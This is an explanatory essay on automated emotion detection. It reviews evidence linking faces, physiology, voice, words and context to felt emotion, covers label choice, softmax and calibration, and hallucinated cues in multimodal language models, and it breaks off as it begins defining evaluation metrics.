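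An experiment described in *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* shows how rarely faces can match the feelings people report. Volunteers watched the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Of the 14 who reported only disgust, one made the expected face, and of the 11 who reported surprise, none did.

Specificity is harder to estimate because most studies do not report how often people make the face without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues give examples instead of an average. One is the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks (AU6) as well as the lip corners (AU12) and which many people take as a sign of real happiness. In one study of judo fighters filmed just after winning a match, 8 of 55 made this smile, all while interacting with someone. In another, 25 of 119 did. Whether fighters were engaging with the audience predicted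 the smile better than how happy they said they were.

Scherer and Ceschi asked 110 airport passengers who had just reported lost luggage how they felt, and asked the agents at the counter how the passengers seemed to feel. Judges later watched video of 40 of the passengers. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019) describe the study in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*. Passengers who gave Duchenne smiles seemed to both the agents and the judges to be in good humour, but the smiles were only weakly related to how the passengers rated their own feelings. A detector trained to agree with the judges would have learned to label these passengers cheerful.

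Scherer separates "push" effects, in which changes in the body shape the face or voice, from "pull" effects, in which people adjust their face or voice to fit a social convention. A smile at a clerk who is looking for your suitcase is probably mostly a pull effect. A camera records the same muscle movements in either case.

Lowered brows (AU4) are as ambiguous as smiles. *A Psychological Guide to Upper Face Botulinum Toxin Injections* lists anger, irritation, confusion, concentration, scepticism, pain, physical effort and triumph among the states that go with them. Most of these are common in a classroom, and teachers want to see concentration. Smiles can mislead there too, since people in one experiment smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one.

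### The same numbers read two ways

Psychologists who defend the link between emotions and faces dispute the meaning of these averages more than the averages themselves. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that the link is substantial because it is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and exceeds 76% of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology. The review *Faking It Isn't Making It* cites both sides and concludes that the relationship is above chance but "weak and variable".

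Both descriptions can be right, because they use different standards. A correlation of .30 is respectable for a psychological theory, where many causes act at once and the researcher wants to know whether one of them matters. But squaring it gives .09, so differences in the expected face account for about 9% of the differences in how strongly people say they feel the emotion. The 9% figure is the relevant one for a robot that speaks to one child about one moment.

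### Professional actors

People in laboratories may hold back their facial expressions. Actors, by contrast, need audiences to understand what a character feels. Le Mau and colleagues used 604 photographs from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz, who had given well-known actors short scenes to play. In one scene, a biker comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

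The researchers had 839 people read the scenes without the photographs and rate them for 13 emotions, and they assigned each scene to the emotion with the highest rating. Three trained coders recorded the action units in each photograph. A match score then compared each face with the expected one:

match = 2 × (action units in common) / (action units in the one face + action units in the other)

If the expected face for sadness consists of AUs 1, 4 and 15, and an actor shows AUs 1, 4, 17 and 25, the two faces share two AUs. The score is twice that number divided by the sum of the AUs in each face (3 + 4), which gives 4/7, or 0.57. A score of 1 means the two faces have exactly the same AUs.

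For most emotions the typical score was below 0.4, which the researchers counted as weak. Only fear, happiness and surprise reached the moderate band for both reliability and specificity. Awe also had a moderate match, but this was based on only two scenes. Actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, much like ordinary people in earlier studies. Half of the scowls in the collection came from scenes with some other emotion. Le Mau and colleagues report this as specificity, but engineers use "precision" for the share of scowls that come from angry scenes.

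Even in the 444 most intense scenes, the actors came no closer to the expected faces, and the share of matching faces that belonged to a different emotion rose from 58% to 77% on average. This may be because readers saw several emotions at once in the intense scenes; the biker, for example, may be shocked as well as furious.

The researchers also had an algorithm group the scenes by their ratings, without specifying which emotions to look for. In 34 of the 80 groups it produced, the actors' faces were at least moderately similar. Only one of those 34 matched an expected expression, the one for fear. In another group, all the actors smiled with AUs 6, 7 and 12, and the scenes were about happiness, interest, pride and surprise.

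This is good evidence that skilled people can convey an emotion without the textbook expression, but weaker evidence about what faces do when people feel something. The actors were posing, and the photographs could not show movement. An actor in a book of portraits also has a reason to avoid the obvious expression. Barrett, whose theory predicts this result, was one of the researchers.

Untrained people come closer to the expected expressions when they pose. Barrett and colleagues compare two studies, one of students from Canada and Gabon and the other of students from China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States. When asked to show an emotion, the students produced the expected faces with moderate to strong consistency for anger, fear and surprise, but only weakly for disgust and sadness. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, Japanese adults who acted out a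 described situation clearly showed the intended emotion only for happiness and surprise. A detector that sees only faces is therefore poorly suited to recognizing sadness, since people's expressions of it do not match closely even when they are trying to show it.

### What the Hadza call the faces

If the expected faces evolved as signals, as Ekman's followers hold, people everywhere should be able to read them, including people who have seen few films and no feelings charts. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*. The Hadza live in northern Tanzania and hunt and gather much of their food. The researchers showed 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans six posed faces (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) and asked them to describe each in their own words.

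The Americans gave the expected emotion word, or a synonym, 73% of the time and the Hadza 24%. Among the 17 Hadza who spoke little Swahili and had no schooling, the figure was 25%. The Americans named a mental state in 97% of their answers and the Hadza in 70%. In earlier work with the Himba of Namibia, people often described similar faces by what the person was doing, such as crying, laughing or looking.

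Earlier studies that found agreement across cultures mostly gave people a short list of words or photographs to choose from. Gendron and colleagues argue that this method inflates agreement, noting that it can make even invented emotions look universal. A defender of universal expressions could reply that asking people to describe faces in their own words can understate agreement, because someone can recognise a sad face, say "he is crying", and have that answer counted as a failure.

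The Hadza study tested how people label posed faces. It did not measure how Hadza people's faces move when they are sad, and Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured facial movements during emotions in any small, remote society. The result does show that learning is a large part of why an American immediately calls the face in the standard photograph "sad".

### 45,231 recordings

The largest study on the other side, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), recorded people's reactions to short videos instead of starting from six expected faces. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched at home while a webcam recorded them. The videos showed subjects such as births, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes. The viewers then chose from 34 emotion words and rated the strength of each. This produced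 45,231 recordings of reactions to 2,185 videos.

Human raters and a neural network described each face with 102 numbers. The researchers used these numbers to predict how people said a video had made them feel, with a model fitted only to other videos. When they averaged the faces of everyone who had watched a video, the predictions correlated with the average reported feeling at .70 in the United States and .80 in Japan. From the faces, they could distinguish at least 12 of the 21 kinds of feeling that English and Japanese speakers both reported. Seven of those 12 are not among Ekman's six.

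The researchers also found that many apparent cultural differences were differences in how strong the expressions were. A model trained on American faces failed on Japanese ones, with a correlation of .01. After they rescaled the faces within each country, so that a faint smile in Japan counted as much as a broad one in America, the correlation rose to .67. This supports the view that people in both countries make broadly the same movements for the same feelings, rather than each culture inventing its own expressions.

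For the robot, however, the other result of the study matters more. When the researchers used a single person's recording instead of the average, the correlation with the average reported feeling fell to .26 in the United States and .14 in Japan. One American's face captured 14.5% of the variation in expression that mattered for the prediction. Averaging helps because the quirks of individual viewers cancel out, and the formula in the paper gives the gain for N viewers:

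share captured = 0.145N / (1 − 0.145 + 0.145N)

Averaging ten viewers captures 63%, and averaging thirty captures 84%. A film studio can film thirty people to find out whether a comedy is funny, but the robot has only one child in front of it and no group to average.

Cowen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their data do not support treating facial movements as diagnostic of a person's emotional state. Their figure for single Americans is close to the .30 of Durán and Fernández-Dols, although it measures something slightly different, so the two groups' findings on individual faces are much closer than their papers' titles suggest. More encouragingly for machine detection, Cowen and colleagues found that a person's own face predicted that person's reported feelings better than the face of someone else watching the same video, so faces carry some information about the individual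 and not only about the video. They could not estimate how accurate such predictions could become, because they did not know how consistently people rate their own feelings.

Two details limit what the study implies for a classroom. Its instructions told viewers to use their faces expressively so that others could understand their feelings, because some people in a pilot had held back. A child doing a worksheet has had no such instruction. Viewers' faces also did not distinguish sadness from anger, which fell into a single group. Cowen was then at Hume AI, a company that develops expression-reading software, so he had no obvious reason to understate the results.

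### Heart, skin and brain

Signals from inside the body look more promising, since few people can fake their pulse. When something matters to a person, the autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's automatic functions, may speed up the heart, change the breathing and open the sweat glands. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and two electrodes can detect the change. The reading doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but someone still has to interpret it.

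In 2018 Siegel and colleagues, with Barrett as senior author, published the most comprehensive meta-analysis of bodily changes in emotion. Barrett and colleagues summarise the pooled evidence as showing that no emotion has its own set of bodily changes, even a set that is only probable. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same, so a rise is an unreliable sign of anger. It is also not very specific to anger, because blood pressure rises in many other emotions.

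Single experiments often find patterns that separate one emotion from another, but the patterns change from study to study, even when researchers use the same methods and the same kind of volunteers. The same happens with brain scans, where algorithms find one pattern of activity for sadness or fear in one study and a different pattern in another. Barrett and colleagues do not conclude that the variation is random. It may depend on the situation, since one frightened person runs and another freezes, which place different demands on the heart. Or the instruments may be too crude. Better detectors may therefore be possible, but builders don't yet have a consistent pattern to use.

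Heart rate and skin conductance track the body's activation better than they track any particular emotion, but that activation is not the same as the arousal people report. In the webcam study, English and Japanese speakers agreed fairly well on how pleasant the videos made them feel (a correlation of .74) but not at all on how aroused they felt (−.065).

Wearable devices take these measurements outside the laboratory. A wristband can shine light into the skin to count heartbeats, and some models also have electrodes that measure sweat. Laboratory volunteers sit still, and the researcher knows what they have just seen. At school, a child's pulse rises when she runs up the stairs, and her skin conducts electricity better in a warm room. A motion sensor helps the software account for the running, but it does not help distinguish a child who dreads going on stage from one who can't wait, since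 both may be sitting still with racing hearts.

Readings also shift from day to day, as they did in Picard's recordings of one person. A wristband that compares a child's readings with her own from that morning will therefore make fewer mistakes than one that compares them with a fixed standard or with other children's.

Barrett and colleagues recommend following individual people through many situations, recording their bodies, faces, voices and surroundings together, and asking them to annotate the recordings with how they felt. This might reveal that a particular child has her own pattern, even if children in general share none. Software would need many of her own reports and a great deal of recording to learn that pattern, and a school might find that much recording hard to justify.

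### Voice and words

A tense speaker's throat muscles tighten, which tends to raise pitch, and breathing out harder makes the voice louder. Speech also tends to speed up. These changes occur in anger, fear and delight, while sadness, boredom and tiredness tend to make speech lower, quieter and slower. Like skin conductance, pitch and loudness are therefore better indicators of how activated a person is than of whether the person is pleased.

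Scherer's pull effects are also strong in voices. Teachers show children how to read aloud with expression, so a seven-year-old doing the voice of an angry giant may sound angrier than she ever does in a real quarrel. A high voice may only mean that the speaker is a small child. As with the pulse, comparing a speaker with her own usual voice removes some of these errors, but acted anger can still be mistaken for real anger.

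Words, unlike pitch, can name an emotion and its cause. "I'm sad because Mia won't play with me" is better evidence than any facial movement. Such a sentence has high specificity, since children who aren't sad seldom volunteer it, but low reliability, since most sad children don't either. A program that only counts emotional words loses much of this advantage. It will flag a child who reads out "the little bear was very sad" and miss one who describes something alarming in cheerful words, like the message about a painkiller overdose in Sofroniew and colleagues' test.

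People also say what manners require. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, described by Barrett and colleagues, preschool children received a beautifully wrapped present containing something disappointing, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. With the adult watching, they smiled and said thank you, but they often looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the object. A detector that used only the smile and the thanks would have wrongly classified the children as pleased, even though the two cues agreed.

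Adding sensors helps less when the cues they detect share a cause. Suppose a smile and a bright voice are each three times as common in happy children as in others. If the two cues were independent within each group, the combination would be nine times as common in happy children. But politeness produces the smile and the bright voice together, so the second cue adds less than this calculation suggests. Extra cues help most when they go wrong for different reasons, as the children's words of thanks and their slumped shoulders did.

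In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Tracy, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, and her fellow commentators argue that facial expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one-to-one. They propose measuring the face together with the voice, body and head movements, which could help to identify expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

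### What context adds

*Context Reconsidered* opens its argument with a close-up of a woman's face that viewers read differently once they know the occasion. She is the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A century ago, the Soviet film-maker Lev Kuleshov made the same point by showing audiences an actor's neutral face after a shot of a bowl of soup, a dead woman in a coffin or a little girl with a doll. They saw a different emotion in the face each time.

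Le Mau and colleagues measured the effect by having separate groups of people rate their photographs of actors alone, the written scenes alone, and the two together. Ratings of the pairs correlated more strongly with ratings of the scenes (median correlation .84) than with ratings of the faces (.66). Anger was the only emotion for which the face contributed more than the scene.

These ratings measure what observers infer, and observers who have read that a man's motorcycle has just been damaged can guess his emotion without looking at him. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that a robot should rely on the situation. A robot that relied only on the situation would label every child at a birthday party happy, including the child with the broken sunglasses. Context is most useful for choosing between explanations of a cue that is already there. If the software has been told that a child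 was given a hard sum, it has reason to interpret her lowered brows as concentration. A teacher who knows that a pupil always frowns when he reads can use that knowledge in the same way.

### The cues compared

None of these cues is good enough on both counts to identify one child's emotion by itself. They fail in different ways, so the choice among them depends on which error is acceptable for a particular use.

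| Cue | What the system records | What it tracks best | Usual false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Movements of facial muscles | Amusement, joy, disgust and surprise, when averaged over many people | Concentration as anger or sadness; politeness as happiness |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Physical effort and arousal | Running or eager anticipation as fear |
| Skin conductance | Sweat on the skin | Arousal | A warm room as stress |
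| Brain activity | Blood flow or electrical signals | Differences within a single experiment | A pattern from one group of volunteers as a general sign of an emotion |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and speed | Arousal | Lively reading as excitement; tiredness as sadness |
| Words | What the person says or writes | What the person is able and willing to tell | "I'm fine" as contentment; a line from a story as the reader's own feeling |
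| Context | Place, company and recent events | What most people would feel there | A disappointed child at a party as happy |

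## Training a detector and choosing what counts as the right answer

After choosing which cues to record, a builder has to connect them to emotions. Programmers used to write those connections by hand, but now they usually collect many recordings, label each one with an emotion such as "sad", and run software that adjusts itself until its answers fit the labels. The labels serve as the right answers, so whoever supplies them decides what the detector learns to predict.

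### Whose answer counts

A training clip might show a girl looking down at her desk, with the label "sad". The label may record the emotion a director told her to act, what viewers thought she felt, or what she said she felt.

Acted recordings are convenient because the builder knows each label in advance and can request equal numbers of every emotion. But a detector trained on them learns how people show sadness when asked to, which may be a poor guide to how a child behaves when actually sad. Listeners also do not always recognize the emotion an actor was asked to show. *MES-P* (2018) describes a collection of acted Mandarin speech in which listeners named the intended emotion 86.5% of the time on average. One listener reached 94% and another only 79%.

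In many large collections, the labels come from people who looked at or listened to the recordings. A detector trained on these labels predicts what such observers would answer, which supports "You look sad" but not "You are sad". Bucci, Marino and Beschastnikh (2023), in *Affective Robots Need Therapy*, compare the problem to building a happiness detector for dogs. Nobody can ask the dog, so the labels would come from people who know it well, and a detector of tail-wagging would be easier to justify. Bucci and colleagues argue that detecting human happiness is more like detecting a dog's than engineers admit, and that judging it takes too much interpretation for a classifier to be suitable.

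A detector trained on self-report labels predicts what people say about their own feelings, which is as close as a builder can get to detecting that someone is sad. Such labels are scarce. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys datasets in which self-report appears mainly where volunteers wore sensors, watched music videos or film clips, and rated their reactions. One dataset of this type, SEED, takes its labels from the films rather than from volunteers' ratings, so a detector trained on it learns to predict which kind of film was playing.

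The person's conversation partner can also supply labels. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020) collected labels for the same conversations from the speaker, the partner and outside observers, because the partner knows the situation and the outsiders may not. A teacher labelling a pupil's emotions would be in a position more like the partner's.

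People's own reports of their emotions and outside annotators' labels disagree a good deal. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to submit 729 of their own social media posts and mark the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Agreement between their majority answers and the writers' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than others. Language models matched the writers' labels better than both groups did on most emotions. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found agreement of about 0.21, on a similar scale, between participants in customer-service exchanges and outside annotators.

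El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested how this gap affects a detector. They trained models on podcast clips whose valence and arousal observers had rated, then ran them on unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state. On their measure, 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means none. A model that used the sound of the voice scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of arousal but 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, a model that used the words fell from 0.64 to 0.31. The observers' ratings agreed with the speakers' no better, at about zero for arousal and 0.30 for valence, so the models had learned to match observers even where observers and speakers disagreed.

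Valence was much easier to predict when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. One language model's estimates agreed with the speakers' at 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues, and agreement was near zero for the least significant. The model also judged which monologues were significant, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its judgements, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It would mean, however, that a robot has a better chance of judging a child's feelings when she is telling it about her dead cat than when she is reading out a sum.

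Self-reports also depend on when people give them. In a second collection, of acted conversations, speakers rated themselves only after watching their own recordings, and they agreed with observers far more closely, at 0.56 for arousal and 0.78 for valence. People who watch themselves on video are partly observers, and El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing is a likely reason for the closer agreement.

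### One hundred clips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a builder has 100 clips, each showing a child who said afterwards that she felt either happy or sad. Observers watch the clips and agree with the child on 60 of them. The builder then trains a detector on the observers' labels. It agrees with the observers on 90 clips, so it will probably be sold as "90% accurate".

To see how often the detector matches the children, look at the 10 clips on which it departs from the observers. With only two possible answers, departing means giving the opposite one. If the observers had matched the child on all 10 of those clips, the detector loses them and matches the children on 50. If the observers had been wrong about all 10, the detector gains them and matches on 70. In general, if *x* of the 10 departures fall on clips where the observers had matched the child,

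matches with self-report = (60 − x) + (10 − x) = 70 − 2x

If the detector's 10 departures from the observers' answers fall at random, about 6 will be on clips the observers got right, and the detector will match the children on 58 clips. In the worst case it will match them on 50, so a "90% accurate" detector could do no better than a coin toss at identifying what the children said they felt. A detector that agreed with the observers on all 100 clips would still match the children on exactly 60. The builder can find the real figure only by collecting the children's own answers. Adding more emotions to the list leaves the limits at 50 and 70 but makes 70 harder to reach, because a detector that rejects the observers' wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

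### From the camera image to a score

A typical face detector works in stages. It first looks for a face in the picture and cuts out the rectangle that contains it. If it misses the face, or mistakes a poster on the classroom wall for one, every later stage works on the wrong input.

Next it measures the face. One common method places points along the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. In *See the Emotion*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a standard program to find 68 such points, then drew them as simple line faces that hide who the person is. Software can estimate action units from points like these and from changes in the skin, such as the furrow between lowered brows. Or a neural network can learn its own features directly from the pixels, finding the patterns that best help it reproduce the labels. Action units have the advantage that a trained human coder can check them. Learned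 features may capture more, but nobody chose them, and some may reflect the lighting or the kind of people in the training pictures.

The detector then computes a score for each emotion on its list, usually by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding up the results. An invented detector with three emotions might use

sad = AU4 + 2 × AU15

angry = AU4

happy = 2 × AU12

The child working out a long word has fully lowered brows (AU4 = 1), the corners of her mouth are slightly down (AU15 = 0.5) and she isn't smiling (AU12 = 0). Her scores are 2 for sad, 1 for angry and 0 for happy.

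Training starts with more or less random weights. The software goes through the labelled examples repeatedly, changing the weights a little each time so that the labelled emotion gets a higher score. If nearly every training picture with lowered brows is labelled "angry" or "sad", the detector is unlikely to learn to connect lowered brows with concentration.

### Why the percentages always add up to 100

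Raw scores can be any numbers, so the software usually converts them into percentages with a formula called softmax. For an emotion *i* with score zᵢ,

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (sum of e^z over every emotion on the list)

where e is about 2.718. For the child's scores of 2, 1 and 0, the sum is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11. Dividing each term by this sum gives 67% for sad, 24% for angry and 9% for happy.

The division guarantees that the percentages add up to 100, whatever the picture shows. They depend only on the differences between the scores. If the child were hungry and the evidence for all three emotions were weak, her scores might be −3, −4 and −5, and softmax would again give 67%, 24% and 9%. The "67% sad" on a screen therefore means that sad scored higher than the other emotions on the list by a certain margin, not that the child is probably sad. An extra "neutral" category helps with blank faces,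 but a hungry or concentrating child may not have one.

A builder can avoid this by training a separate yes-or-no output for each emotion and converting its score, z, to a probability with the formula e^z / (1 + e^z). Scores of −3, −4 and −5 then become about 5%, 2% and 1%, low enough to give the robot a reason not to name any emotion.

The percentages can mislead even when one of the listed emotions is present, because networks tend to be overconfident, according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026). A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. To measure the mismatch, engineers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a detector gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60%, of which 55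 are right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, and their average, 12.5 points, is the expected calibration error.

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, T, before softmax. With T = 2, the child's scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and "sad" falls from 67% to 51%. The emotions stay in the same order, so the detector gives the same answers with less confidence. Engineers choose the value of T that makes confidence match accuracy most closely on a set of labelled examples.

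Accuracy here still means agreement with the observers' labels. If the detector in the 100-clip example reported 90% confidence on every clip, it would be perfectly calibrated against those labels but match the children's own answers on between 50 and 70 clips.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) cites tests in which networks became poorly calibrated on degraded images, a problem that temperature scaling only partly corrected. The paper also distinguishes two reasons for doubt that a single confidence score combines. A face may be ambiguous enough that people would disagree about it too, or the image may be unlike anything in the training set, for example because the classroom is dark. The builder should probably have the robot give no answer in the dark classroom, but the robot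 could reasonably offer two possibilities for the ambiguous face. Withholding answers reduces errors, but the detector then covers fewer cases.

### When the observers disagree

Annotators usually have to choose one emotion word from a list of six or seven. Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026), in *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, compare this to labelling a cyan object when the only choices are "green" and "blue". They cite AffectNet, a widely used collection of face photographs from the web, whose annotators agreed on only about 60% of labels. According to Wu and colleagues, it has about 319,000 photographs, each labelled by one or two annotators. Disagreement is easier to see with more annotators. For *Chehre* (2026), an average of about 30 people rated each of 2,111 videos of facial expressions. Their agreement on the best label was about 0.31, where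 1 is perfect agreement, although nearly all of them were students of about the same age.

When people disagree about a label, the usual remedy is a majority vote, which discards information. Suppose five listeners hear a clip, and two say "sad", two say "tired" and one says "angry". If the tie-breaking rule picks "sad", a detector that answers "tired" counts as wrong, even though just as many listeners chose that label. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes this problem. Some builders throw out the difficult cases instead. One image collection kept only 25.9% of its candidate pictures after the vote, according to Wu and colleagues. A detector trained on the remaining cases gets few examples of the ambiguous ones it will meet in use.

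Several research groups now keep the votes and train the detector to predict how they split. If three of five observers say "sad" and two say "tired", the label becomes 60% sad and 40% tired. During training the software computes a penalty for each answer and changes the weights to reduce it:

penalty = −0.6 × ln p(sad) − 0.4 × ln p(tired)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the detector answers 60% and 40%, matching the votes. An answer of 99% and 1% gives 1.85. With the single label "sad", the penalty would be −ln p(sad), which keeps falling as p(sad) approaches 100%. Ordinary training therefore pushes the detector towards certainty even though viewers disagreed about the clip. A builder can also draw one of the five votes at random each time the clip comes up, which on average trains the detector towards the vote percentages. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares this method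 with training on them directly.

A detector that predicts how people will vote on a face can be right to predict a split vote, so its confidence needs careful handling. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) computes a separate confidence score from how evenly the predicted votes are spread, and fits it to the chance that the detector's top answer matches the majority. This step cannot change the predicted votes, so it does not make the detector more decisive about ambiguous faces. The gain over temperature scaling was small.

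Most existing collections no longer have the individual votes, or never had enough of them. Cardia Neto and colleagues rebuilt distributions for AffectNet from its ratings of valence and arousal. They used earlier work by Russell, which gave 151 emotion words a typical position and spread on those two scales and a third, the sense of control. For each face, they estimated the third value, merged words that overlapped heavily, and calculated how likely the face's position was under each remaining word. To check the results, they asked people to set a slider from 0 to 1 for each emotion. Whatever the sliders left over counted as neutral, so people could report seeing hardly any emotion. Someone who set sadness to 0.3 and anger to 0.1, for example, left 0.6 for neutral.

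Sliders and votes measure different things. Cardia Neto and colleagues treat an expression as a mixture of emotions, as cyan is a mixture of green and blue. Votes show how many people chose each word, and each voter may have been quite sure. A child may be wholly sad while onlookers split 60 to 40 over which word fits her face. A builder who displays "60% sad" should know whether it means that sadness makes up 60% of the expression or that 60% of people chose "sad". Neither figure measures how sad the child is.

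### Language models that describe before they decide

Newer systems do most of this work with a single general-purpose model, a multimodal language model that accepts pictures, sound and video as well as text. Separate components turn the video frames and audio into lists of numbers like those that represent words. The model then writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation based on the recording, the instruction and what it has already written. Depending on the instruction, the reply can be a single label, a pair of ratings or a paragraph of explanation. Wu and colleagues report that such models are now competitive with specialised detectors and handle a wider range of tasks.

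The prompt now does part of what training used to do. In *AICA-Bench* (2026), a test of how models interpret emotion in images, one prompt has the model describe the person's posture and facial expression, then write the chosen emotion on the last line. Another prompt, about the emotion a picture might evoke in viewers, offers joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and sadness but no "none of these", so a prompted model can still be forced to choose from a fixed list.

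Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, put a model of this kind into a delivery robot. The robot was programmed to stop too far from the person it was serving, record the reaction, and send the clip to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the request "Please describe what emotions the human is expressing in 1-2 sentences." A second prompt used the description to rewrite the robot's apology. Someone who laughed heard "What a wonderful laugh!" before the apology. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted version.

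The researchers had first compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with an older system, a face classifier combined with an object detector, on 36 videos of people making a bird feeder with a robot's help. They scored how closely each system's output matched the meaning of observers' descriptions. Gemini scored 0.86 and the older system 0.77. The older system tended to give a negative reading where observers saw concentration, the same mistake as saying that the child with the long word was sad. But when the researchers made Gemini choose one of seven emotion words, it did not do significantly better than the face classifier. Its advantage came largely from describing the whole scene, including what the person was doing.

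In the delivery experiment, Gemini's descriptions scored only 0.69 against what the participants said they felt. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to the gap between how people look and how they feel. However, the two scores come from different tasks, and this measure gives high values even to crude output. The older system scored 0.77 with answers such as "neutral person, scissors, chair". The size of the drop therefore means little, though its direction fits the findings of El-Tawil and colleagues.

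*Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without extra training, general models do worse at recognizing emotion than at other tasks that combine pictures, sound and text. Developers therefore train them further on emotion data and, increasingly, reward them for good answers. Some teams train the model to state how confident it is, or let it name any emotions that seem plausible instead of choosing from a list. The survey finds that models still do poorly on unfamiliar material and rare emotions, and transfer poorly between cultures.

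The labels in this further training often come from other models. For example, models wrote the descriptions for one collection of more than 115,000 clips, with some human help. The "right answer" is then a model's estimate of what an observer would say, one step further from the person in the clip. According to *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026), earlier research found that language models reliably reproduce the most common human label but not how the other answers are distributed. Builders who replace annotators with models may therefore lose the disagreement between annotators that other builders are trying to keep.

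### Cues that were never there

A teacher can check a model's explanation of its answer. If the explanation mentions a trembling lip, she can look for one. But the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, and it can describe a trembling lip that the camera never recorded. Researchers call this hallucination.

In *EmotionHallucer*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures that match the first two questions about the classroom robot. A model can miss, misread or make up a cue, such as an angry tone of voice, or it can get the cues right and draw the wrong conclusion from them. They tested 38 models with pairs of yes-or-no questions, in which one question tested basic understanding and the other contained something false. The model had to answer both correctly, so guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs.

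Among models that could handle text, pictures, sound and video, two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 got about 45% of the pairs right. Emotion-LLaMA, a model built for emotion recognition, got 15%. It answered 73% of the basic questions correctly but only 33% of those with false content, and it tended to answer "yes". Models did best on questions about the psychology of emotion and worse on pictures, sound and video, so a model may correctly answer that sad people tend to speak quietly and still misidentify how someone is speaking. Having the models list the cues, predict, explain the prediction and then predict again raised scores by an average of 9.9 points.

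Leading questions may not show how often models make mistakes unprompted. For *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Zeng, Song and colleagues (2026) collected open-ended explanations from 19 models for 532 samples. They split each explanation into separate claims and had another model check every claim against the recording. The share of unsupported claims ranged from about 15% to 42%. Emotion-LLaMA did badly here too, with 78% of its claims about body movement unsupported. Larger models and models that used sound as well as pictures were not reliably better.

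For one of the better models, 6% of claims about visible cues were unsupported, compared with 19% of its inferences. Checking the cues would catch few of that model's errors, because most occurred in the step from cue to emotion. The models that did the checking were from the same Qwen family as the models with the lowest error rates, which may have biased the results in favor of Qwen models. Three human experts scored 100 cases, and their scores correlated with the automatic ones at 0.84, so the overall results are probably sound. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current models may make fewer unsupported claims.

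Invented cues are especially damaging because a model builds each new sentence on the ones before it. In one example, the model R1-Omni described a woman with raised eyebrows, widened eyes and a loud, aggressive voice, and concluded that she was angry. In fact she was looking down, her voice was falling and she was sad. Once the raised eyebrows were in the text, anger was a natural continuation. Even when R1-Omni's reasoning passed the check, its final answer was unsupported 53% of the time, against 13% for a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Omni. Zeng and colleagues suggest that training on emotion data may teach a model to produce fitting emotional phrases while weakening the link between its evidence and its answer.

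Zeng and colleagues' remedy checks each sentence as the model writes it, makes the model rewrite any sentence with unsupported claims, and continues the answer only from the best-supported version. This cut R1-Omni's unsupported claims from 41% to 31%, but at the recommended setting it took about two and a half minutes per answer, far too long for a robot in conversation with a child. The corrected models also became more cautious. One had inferred pride from a man's calm face and trembling voice, but after the correction it answered that it could not determine his emotional state. They count such answers as a limitation, but this may be the most accurate answer available to a robot that has only a few seconds of video of a child.

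## Measuring how often the detector is right

Companies that sell emotion detectors usually sum up their quality in one number, accuracy, which is the share of all answers that match the labels. Accuracy is a poor measure for uncommon emotions. If a child is sad in 5% of the moments when a classroom robot looks at her, a program that never outputs "sad" is 95% accurate and also useless. Engineers therefore use three other measures, which separate one kind of mistake from another:

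hit rate = sad cases flagged / all sad cases

false-alarm rate = other cases flagged / all other cases

precision = sad cases flagged / all cases flagged

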